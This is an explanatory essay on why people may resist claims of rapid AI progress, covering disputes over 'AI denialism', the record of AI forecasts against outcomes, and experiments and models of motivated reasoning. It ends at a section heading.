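# Why people may resist claims of rapid AI progress: motivated reasoning, status and money in technology communities

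## What counts as resisting a claim about AI progress

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, developers, researchers and commentators have repeatedly claimed that artificial intelligence (AI) systems are gaining abilities quickly, or soon will. Many people reject these claims, including some who work in technology and know it well. They may have evidence on their side, or they may remember earlier products that the same industry oversold. Those who believe the claims often say that people doubt AI's progress because they would lose income, standing or peace of mind if it were real. The same suspicion can apply to believers, since a company that sells AI profits when the public believes in it.

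It helps to know exactly what a person is rejecting before asking whether motives such as status or money explain the rejection. Arguments about AI tend to mix claims about what the systems can do, what they will change, and whether anyone should want them.

### Capability, impact and desirability

A capability claim concerns what AI systems can do. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recounts that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it and reported the next day that all the steps were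 valid. Few capability claims can be checked this conclusively, and even this one covers only mathematics. The same article raises the possibility that models able to solve the field's hardest problems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) point out in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that people use "AI" to mean computing methods, individual models, finished applications, data centres and hypothetical machines, so a claim about one of these may be false of another. They note that protesters' posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. Two people who disagree about whether "AI" is advancing may have different things in mind.

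An impact claim concerns what AI will change in jobs, output or daily life, and a person can accept AI's abilities while rejecting the predicted impact. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, does roughly this. In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he said that AI already writes most software code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides such work into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes checking the result, maintaining it and answering for it when it fails. AI has shortened the middle part, and the other two have expanded to fill the time saved. He therefore expects the large economic effects to take decades. Mounk countered that AI might take over the other two parts as well within three, five or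 ten years. This is a fair objection to Narayanan's forecast about work, but neither man disputed that AI can code.

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor accept claims about AI's present abilities more readily than claims about its future ones. *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 paper behind the interview, separates AI methods, the applications people build on them and the adoption of those applications, and argues that the three move at different speeds. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the usual idea of "superintelligence" incoherent. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby makes a similar distinction between the frontier and its deployment. In an interview in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, he says he thinks the technology is accelerating very fast but companies will still need a good while to reorganise around it.

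Whether AI progress is desirable is a separate question, which test scores and employment figures can't settle alone. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September 2026, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories accept that language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now solve major open problems in many fields. But they think AI companies are doing harm by treating such problems as a benchmark for comparing AI systems, because they see solving a problem as only a means to understanding, and mass-produced answers may crowd out that understanding. The signatories are some of the people best placed to judge mathematical ability, and they object to the companies' conduct while accepting their central claim.

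Much public argument overlooks people like these. In 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided commentators into those who think AI is real and dangerous and those who think it is fake and "sucks". Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, objected that Newton had misdescribed both who the sceptics were and what they believed. Newton's division also combines a claim about capability ("fake") with what is mostly a verdict ("sucks"), so a person who finds AI powerful and detestable, or real but slow to matter, fits neither camp.

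Philosophical redefinition can blur the same distinction. After the Riemann announcement, De Toffoli and Duede proposed in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share, follow and learn from, which would exclude Alpöge's 17 million lines. That may be a good account of what mathematicians value, but it doesn't diminish the AI's ability, since a machine still produced a chain of steps that establishes the theorem. A reader who saw only the headline could easily think otherwise.

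### Doubt, resistance and refusal

People can doubt a claim about what AI can do, resist it, or refuse AI altogether. Someone who doubts the claim thinks it is unlikely to be true. Someone who resists it changes their view less than the evidence warrants. Someone who refuses AI declines to use or support it, and may do so for reasons unrelated to what they believe it can do.

Someone can doubt a claim without resisting it, because resistance means changing one's estimate less than the evidence warrants. Suppose Ana gives a claim about AI capability a 10% chance of being true, and then sees a test result that is ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false (statisticians call this factor the likelihood ratio). Her odds should rise from 1 to 9 to 10 to 9, or about 53%. If she moves only to 15%, she has treated the likelihood ratio as about 1.6 instead of ten, and the shortfall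 is resistance. Ben starts at 1%, and the same result should take him to about 9%. If he moves that far, he has not resisted the claim, even though he still doubts it more than Ana does. Whether 1% was a reasonable starting estimate is a separate question.

The example also shows why it is hard for an observer to tell whether someone is resisting a claim. If Ana believes that the company behind the test would have announced a triumph whatever the result, the likelihood ratio is closer to one than to ten, and her small update is correct. Enthusiasts also resist evidence when a prediction of rapid progress fails and they remain just as confident.

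In *The Strange, Dark Tale*, the journalist Jesse Singal describes an example from the days after the Riemann announcement. On the day the proof appeared, one critic announced a potentially fatal flaw in it, and accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers passed the news on. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library of proofs declared full confidence in the result. Two days after that, the critic posted a paper insisting that the code did not prove the hypothesis. Doubt on the first day was reasonable, since outsiders had barely begun their checks. Anyone who had read the certification and still kept their old estimate was resisting the claim. But a repost doesn't show what its sender had read, and some people who spread the story may have missed the correction.

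Some people refuse to use AI for reasons that don't depend on how well it works. One participant in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, called her non-use "deliberate" because developers had built the models from people's work without consent. Another felt guilty for having used a language model once. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) found a similar pattern among ethical objections: 25 concerned the environment, 24 concerned the companies' practices or how their tools were produced, and 13 expressed general mistrust of the systems. These counts cover only ethical objections, so they don't show how many scientists avoided the tools because they thought the tools worked poorly.

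Not using AI tools is a poor measure of disbelief in AI progress, because people also avoid the tools for other reasons. Of 38 non-users in *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), about 19% thought the tools were not capable enough, while 23% cited a lack of skills or time and 21% had no need for them. The sample is tiny, and the tools have improved a great deal since. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a survey in Italy, found that 222 of 373 non-users (59.5%) were avoiding chatbots deliberately, but this category combines people who preferred not to use them with people who saw no use in them.

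Refusing to use AI can depend on believing that it works. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) urges mathematicians to keep their research from depending on AI models. It does question whether anyone could be certain of the proof on the day it was announced. But its main complaint is that programs able to investigate deep mathematics are now "instruments of power" in the hands of a few companies, which makes little sense as a complaint unless the programs work.

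Refusing to use AI tools can still lead people to resist claims about AI progress, even without motivated reasoning. People who never use the tools see less of what they can do, and hear about improvements only from others whose word they may already discount.

### Motives and stakes

Motivated reasoning is reasoning toward a conclusion a person wants, usually without realizing it. It differs from lying because the person sincerely believes the conclusion. Psychologists have ways of detecting it that go beyond guessing at motives. A stake is what a person gains or loses in money, standing or peace of mind if a claim is true or is believed. For example, a translator loses work if machines can translate well, while a company looking for investors gains if people believe its machines can, whether or not they can.

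In *Why smart people make weak arguments*, the philosopher Joshua May argues that economic anxiety and anger at large technology companies make intellectuals who criticise AI feel a need to condemn it, and that they then reach for whatever argument is at hand. They can find these arguments ready-made in what May, borrowing from the writer Dan Williams, calls a "marketplace of rationalizations", where commentators earn attention by telling an audience what it already wants to hear. This mechanism is plausible, and it would apply equally to AI enthusiasts.

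People with a stake in a claim can still be right about it. A frightened translator may be right that a particular system translates badly, and a company may be telling the truth about a product it wants to sell. Motive explains why someone holds a belief, but only examining the systems can show whether the belief is true.

### The dispute over "AI denialism"

The psychological explanation entered public debate under a harsher name, denialism. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Mounk sorts the press coverage he objects to into three forms. The first presents chatbots as incompetent, and Mounk answers that anyone who has used them knows better. The second calls AI merely a "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a 2021 paper for a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them. He replies that a machine that does in moments what took skilled people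 weeks will change the world however it works inside. The third claims that the economic effects are overstated, and he responds that firms need time to reorganise around any large invention.

The first form is a capability claim. The second is a claim about mechanism that people use to support a capability claim, and some critics think mechanism matters. In *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*, Singal argued that only usefulness matters for jobs, but he also printed a reply from the writer Osita Nwanevu, who thinks that whether a model really reasons affects whether it can be a doctor or only a doctor's tool. That is a prediction about future performance, and performance can test it. Mounk's third form is an impact claim, and his label fits it badly because someone who accepts his facts but disagrees with his forecast is hardly denying anything. Mounk himself conceded that the promised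 productivity gains had not yet appeared, and that whether new jobs would replace the lost ones was an open question. In his later conversation with Narayanan, he agreed that the transformation would be slower than Silicon Valley expects.

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs the company Unanimous AI, wrote the VentureBeat essay *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*. It is mainly about capability, and it disputes the view that progress has "hit the wall" and that AI output is "slop". Rosenberg believes people hold this view because they face the prospect that humans will no longer be the most intelligent beings on the planet. Denial is the first stage in the popular five-stage account of grief, and he calls the story of an AI bubble a "societal defense mechanism".

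Rosenberg cites a new model, experts' earlier underestimates, and surveys of business investment as evidence of rapid progress, though the surveys bear on adoption more than on ability. He gives no measurement of the grief and introduces the idea as his personal belief. He also reports that many experts who accept the rapid progress feel overwhelmed and somewhat scared, and he counts himself among the worried, so fear alone does not explain why other people disbelieve it.

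Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington and a co-author of the "stochastic parrots" paper, answered Rosenberg in January 2026 with *Resistance Isn't Denialism*. Bender (2026) argues that the label "denialism" is a way to dismiss opponents out of hand by portraying them as afraid, ill-informed or engaged in wishful thinking. She notes that Rosenberg argued against "pundits" and "influencers" without naming any. She also disputes that critics have walked away from the conversation, saying that they organise against data centres, defend artists' work and help shape labour and data rules because they reject the industry's framing. She argues that the term turns the debate into one about whether AI is "a thing", when she wants to discuss who profits from the systems and whom they harm.

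Most of this concerns desirability and power, and there Bender's reply succeeds. Evidence that a model can prove theorems is no answer to a complaint about consent or working conditions, and calling the complaint denial misses it. Richard Stevens, in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, adds that Rosenberg slides from denialism, the rejection of established facts, to denial, an ordinary reaction to bad news, and that the charge prejudices readers before they hear the critics' case. (Stevens has a commitment of his own, as a fellow of an institute that defends human exceptionalism.)

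Bender also disputes claims about AI's ability and impact. She rejects the premises that AI has "promise" and that it will bring unlimited productivity. According to Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, she and Alex Hanna predict in their book *The AI Con* that AI will make people's jobs worse without replacing them. Such claims can be tested against evidence. But when the business professor Ethan Mollick invited critics to try as hard as they could to make the systems work, Bender declined, saying that testing companies' products is not her job. This is consistent with a position of refusal, but it leaves her without first-hand results on what the systems can do, which is where Mounk and Rosenberg have their strongest case.

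Both sides have a stake in the argument, since Rosenberg runs an AI company and Bender's newsletter advertises her book. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, applies the label "denier" to a different group, people who dismiss AI's dangers, which can include AI's keenest promoters.

Neither the grief story nor Bender's rejection of it includes data on why people doubt. Such data would have to show that doubters had good evidence of rapid progress and that something other than the evidence kept them from accepting it. Whether they had good evidence depends partly on how much past forecasts underestimated AI. Possible causes of resistance include a threatened job, wounded professional pride, money and the memory of earlier booms that failed. Which of these causes are supported by evidence, and how strong are they?

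## How far forecasters underestimated AI progress

If the people who doubted rapid AI progress had turned out to be about right, there would be no error for hidden motives to explain. Their accuracy is easier to judge from forecasts with dates and numbers than from general opinions such as "AI is overhyped", which are usually too vague to check. Researchers have collected such forecasts since 2016, and many of the dates have passed.

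### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It later reported the first outcomes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* About half the participants were experts on subjects such as AI, climate or nuclear weapons. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions about world events. Their record seems to reflect skill more than luck. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research by Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions.

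Superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and finally revised them again in mixed groups. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on demanding tests, and it did better on all four than either group expected. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

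| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A low probability isn't a mistake just because the event happens. A forecaster who gives 2.3% to many different events should see about one in 43 of them occur. But here four results that the forecasters had thought unlikely all happened. If the results had been unrelated, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But they were related, because better language models raised all the scores at once, and anyone who failed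 to foresee that would have missed on every question. The tournament is therefore better evidence of one large surprise than of four separate ones. The surprise was larger for the superforecasters, since the experts had thought the Olympiad gold nearly four times as likely.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So participants weren't pessimistic about all technology. In both fields, though, the superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did, so they were more accurate than the experts about hydrogen but less accurate about AI. Over all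 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the mix of questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that moved slowly. The result therefore doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted AI better than the participants did. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

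In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, held a contest in which professional forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. Many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The forecasts were much too low, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts had underestimated progress by even more. Forecasts were too low again in Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023.

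### What AI researchers expected

The best-known case of forecasters getting AI right is a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the survey, noted that many of the predicted dates fell within the next decade, so readers could later check how reliable the experts were.

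In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander checked the researchers' predictions and judged them "just right". Six milestones had come sooner than the median prediction and six were late. The researchers had predicted that AI would be able to write a history essay in 2023, which is when Alexander judged that it could.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording but mostly new respondents. This time nine milestones came earlier than predicted and none came late. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

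Some predictions were about things AI had already done. The program Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, yet the 2022 respondents expected AI to reach that level in 2027. Alexander considers whether the question confused them, but they did just as badly on the milestones that ChatGPT was about to reach. Many of them may not have followed AI outside their own areas or thought about the question before.

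Alexander suggests that people asked about a hard problem pick a delay that sounds sensible, whatever the year. Between the two surveys, the median milestone moved three years further away, although six years had passed and AI had improved. If this is how the researchers answered, the 2016 survey's success was partly luck, because "about six years" was a good answer in 2016 and a bad one in 2022. The earlier survey had other signs of guesswork. Researchers gave Grace a median date of 2061 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for machines doing the same in every occupation.

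The verdict on the 2016 survey is also out of date. Respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, but Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 40 years earlier. The respondents were too optimistic about some more ordinary tasks, including folding laundry and playing the video game Angry Birds, which AI had not mastered when Alexander wrote.

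### Forecasts that were close, or too high

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people for their predictions about 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared the median forecasts with the results and found that they were much more accurate than those in the 2022 tournament.

| Measure | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
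|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
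| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

This test was easier because the forecasts covered only about a year. It was also easier for some respondents because they saw higher starting scores than the table shows, after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath record to 24% and the SWE-bench record to about 72%.

The respondents were also far from typical. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Even so, as a group they did not overestimate progress on the benchmarks. Their forecasts were close on three, somewhat too low on OSWorld and much too low on Cybench. Anyone who expected much less progress in 2025 than these enthusiasts did was therefore too low. This doesn't show that the enthusiasts are right about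 2030, and respondents who expected human-level machines later than that forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as the others.

Forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half. Epoch AI concludes that neither misreading the question nor starting from an outdated figure explains the whole gap. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold.

Some public predictions badly overestimated AI progress. One commentator claimed that an AI agent called Manus, given six more months of improvement, would replace half of all white-collar jobs, a prediction that *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by August 2026, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. The four that failed predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of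 code, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025. The site is anonymous and picks the loudest predictions, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

Most of these failed predictions were about AI's effects on jobs and workplaces, while the large underestimates were of AI's test scores. People who mainly heard the boldest predictions about jobs could see them fail repeatedly even as AI's abilities exceeded expert forecasts. These failures give people a reason to lower their forecasts even if they have no personal motive to do so.

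### The record in 2026

The most recent broad comparison is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, who writes about the prospects for human-level AI, looked at forecasts covering the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. What they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

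Todd's predictions were higher than most but still too low. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

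Forecasters were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Todd himself had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of that level by December 2027.

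Todd blames part of his error on arithmetic. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in one period, someone who adds two points for each later period will expect 10% after a total of four periods, but a score that keeps doubling will reach 32%. The curve has to flatten as it nears 100%, but early in a benchmark's life a straight-line forecast is far too low. Todd also didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he placed many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

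Todd's comparison is informal and doesn't score the groups by a common rule. Its conclusion also favors his own position, since he had argued publicly in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. But he includes the forecasts on which he did badly, and he doesn't claim that people underestimated everything. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. AI can do much better on benchmarks than its usefulness at work would suggest, and forecasters who were wrong about benchmarks were often right about that usefulness.

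Forecasters have also changed their timelines, the dates by which they expect AI to match or surpass people at nearly everything, and not always in the same direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters' dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. In 2023 and 2024 they moved their dates earlier, but nearly all of those who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier again. We wouldn't expect these reversals if forecasters were just clinging to an early or a late date.

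The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, recently moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

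Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply raised their forecasts of AI progress in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was advancing AI about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself was responsible for most of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November 2026. They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

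The new dates are also forecasts, and nobody can score them yet. They rely heavily on a single METR estimate, which put one company's pace at 1.3 to three times the historical pace. Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind that estimate, as the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz was surprised that the estimate had surprised METR's own staff. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many people who changed their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, since the companies had been describing the acceleration openly.

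A larger and more varied panel expects much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

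The panel answered before METR's report on Anthropic. In one short-range forecast, it predicted the longest software tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, already close to both medians.

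### Whether stakes explain the error

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most, even though their careers didn't depend on whether a language model could pass a mathematics test in 2025. They specialised in predicting world events, and accurate forecasts could win them prizes and protect their reputations. Career stakes therefore can't be the whole explanation for underestimating AI.

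AI researchers' forecasts also fit that explanation poorly. Their field gains money and prestige when AI advances, so if these interests simply determined forecasts, researchers would have overestimated progress, but in 2022 and 2024 they underestimated it.

A later survey, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in February 2026, was a rough test of how superforecasters judge AI when their own profession is at stake. It asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, which measures forecasting accuracy. The superforecasters' median answer was 2028, sooner than the experts' 2030 and the public's 2033, although someone protecting their professional standing might be expected to choose a distant date.

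Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected when the institute called the forecasters "bullish". Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that many who gave an early date also thought an AI win would mean little. The benchmark includes many questions about weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgment, and AI systems are tested so often that one has a good chance of a lucky score. These criticisms may be fair, but the company also has a commercial reason to believe them. So having a stake in the outcome could still affect how superforecasters interpret the milestone, even though it didn't lead them to predict a distant date.

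The date turned out to be too late anyway. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, by November 2026. People who simply extended the trend had done better. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, also from Astral Codex Ten, they had long predicted that this would happen in 2026 or 2027.

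The fact that one group erred without a career stake doesn't show that stakes have no effect on others. Nobody in the 2022 tournament measured what participants stood to gain or lose, and almost anyone can have their peace of mind at stake. A translator or a programmer may also have stronger motives to doubt AI than a superforecaster does.

Whether people are resisting depends on how much they change their views once the results come in, not on whether their forecasts were wrong. The institute's 2026 survey gives some idea of this, because it repeated a question it had asked the same panel nine months earlier about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity ranks at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 points, experts by 0.20, and members of the public, who had started lowest, by only 0.07.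 The public's small change could reflect resistance, or most people may have seen little of the new evidence.

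## How motivated reasoning works and how experiments detect it

People usually can't believe something just because they want it to be true. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find reasons that would persuade a neutral observer. Someone who hopes that AI progress is slow therefore needs a reason to believe it, such as a chatbot's blunder or a failed prediction, and both are easy to find.

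Kunda distinguishes two goals in reasoning. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it turns out to be, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Experimenters can strengthen the accuracy goal by telling people that they will have to justify their judgments. People then consider more alternatives and rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. This doesn't remove every bias, because people also need to know a better method of reasoning and recognise it as better. In one experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions thought harder but were swayed more by irrelevant information.

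Most people want both to be accurate and to reach a particular conclusion. In a study that Kunda describes, participants watched a recorded discussion among three people, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person than to the others and remembered more about them, presumably because they wanted to know what their date was like. They also liked that person more. So people can pay close attention to a subject and still be biased about it.

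### How a preference affects reasoning

People's preferences can change how long they look for evidence. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed this in 1992 with two experiments, which Decision Science News describes in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. In one, volunteers put saliva on a paper strip that would supposedly reveal a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Volunteers who believed that a change of colour meant good health waited longer for it than those who believed it meant illness. In the other experiment, volunteers turned over cards containing mostly unflattering information about a student until they had made up their minds about him. Those who liked the student kept turning cards, hoping for something good, while those who disliked him soon stopped.

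Waiting a little longer or reading one more card is sensible, so each volunteer could have defended their behaviour. Researchers can detect the bias only by comparing people who wanted different answers.

People also examine unwelcome evidence more harshly. Edwards and Smith (1996) describe it as widely accepted that people take arguments they agree with at face value and scrutinise the others. For example, someone who doubts AI might respond to a high test score by asking whether the questions had leaked into the system's training data, but accept a low score without asking whether the testers had used an outdated model. Both are good questions, but asking only one of them biases the conclusion. However, Edwards and Smith are writing about what people already believe, which may differ from what they want to believe.

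Motivated reasoning also affects what people remember. Kunda and two colleagues led some students to think that introversion helps people succeed and others to think that extraversion does. The first group recalled more times they had behaved like introverts, and recalled them faster. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found that negotiators remembered more of the facts that favoured their own side.

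The economist Florian Zimmermann studied how motivated reasoning develops over time in an experiment published in 2020. Participants took an intelligence test and then received some information about how they ranked against others. Good and bad news both changed their beliefs about their rank at first. A month later, the good news still had its effect, but the effect of the bad news had faded, and participants who had received bad news were worse at recalling it. They remembered it better when Zimmermann paid them for accurate beliefs, so they had not lost the information entirely. Similarly, a person could be impressed by an AI demonstration and return to their old opinion a few weeks later, without ever having rejected what they saw. *Motivated Memory in Economics* (Amelio and Zimmermann, 2023) reviews this and other research on selective recall.

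What people already know limits how far motivated reasoning can shift their beliefs. The students in Kunda's research were mostly extraverts. When they thought introversion was desirable, they rated themselves as less extraverted, but still as extraverts. In a 1959 experiment, psychologists persuaded people to describe a boring task as "very enjoyable". Those people later rated the task 1.35 on a scale that went up to 5, compared with about −0.45 for people who hadn't praised it, so they had persuaded themselves only that it was mildly pleasant. Motivated reasoning is therefore a better explanation for moderate underestimates of AI than for denial of something that anyone can check.

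When people can't deny bad news, they can decide that it doesn't matter much, while still being accurate about what happened. Kunda cites research in which people came to see an activity as less important to them after someone similar outperformed them at it. In the experiment reported in *Optimistic belief updating and ex post rationalization*, participants who received more bad news about their performance likewise played down how much the task reflected on them.

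### A simple model

Economists have modeled these ideas as a trade-off between comfort and accuracy. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole published an influential model in 2002, which *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) adapted for its experiments. A simplified version needs only two costs.

Suppose the evidence supports a probability p that some claim is true, and a person settles on a belief q. If the claim is unpleasant, believing it causes dread, which costs A × q, where A measures how unpleasant the claim is. Departing from the evidence also has a cost, (c/2)(q − p)², because the person has to explain away what they know and may make bad decisions. The total is

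Aq + (c/2)(q − p)²

This is lowest where a tiny change in q makes no difference to it, which is where A + c(q − p) = 0. The person therefore settles on

q = p − A/c

If p is 0.6, A is 0.1 and c is 0.5, then q is 0.4. Someone who ought to think the claim more likely true than false ends up thinking the opposite. Their total cost is 0.05, slightly less than the 0.06 they would have paid in dread for an honest belief. Doubling c to 1 raises q to 0.5. (If A/c is larger than p, the person's belief goes to zero, since a probability can't be negative.)

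In Engelmann and colleagues' version, c consists of the money a person loses by being wrong and the mental difficulty of fooling oneself, which they assume is greater when the evidence is clear. The model therefore predicts the most distortion when the evidence is ambiguous and a person would lose little money by being wrong. Both conditions hold for someone giving an opinion about what AI will be able to do in 2035. They hold less well for a programmer deciding whether to retrain, who loses money by being wrong.

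If A and c stay the same, so does the gap between q and p. When new evidence raises p from 0.6 to 0.8, q rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the same 20 percentage points that an unbiased person's belief would rise. A constant motive can thus keep someone's estimate too low for years, even though they respond to each new result almost normally. Surveys that track only how much people change their minds could miss this bias.

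The formula lowers q only when A is positive, meaning that the person would rather the claim were false. A is negative for someone who looks forward to powerful AI or sells it. If A is −0.1 and the other numbers stay the same, q is 0.8, and this person overestimates AI by as much as the first person underestimated it.

Fear can also make a bad outcome seem more likely. Some people expect the worst so that it will hurt less if it comes, a habit psychologists call defensive pessimism. Engelmann and colleagues include it in an extension of their model, where it works against wishful thinking. A worker who fears losing a job to AI might therefore underestimate the technology for comfort or overestimate it to be prepared, so we can't predict the direction of the error from the fear alone.

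### Experiments that assign stakes at random

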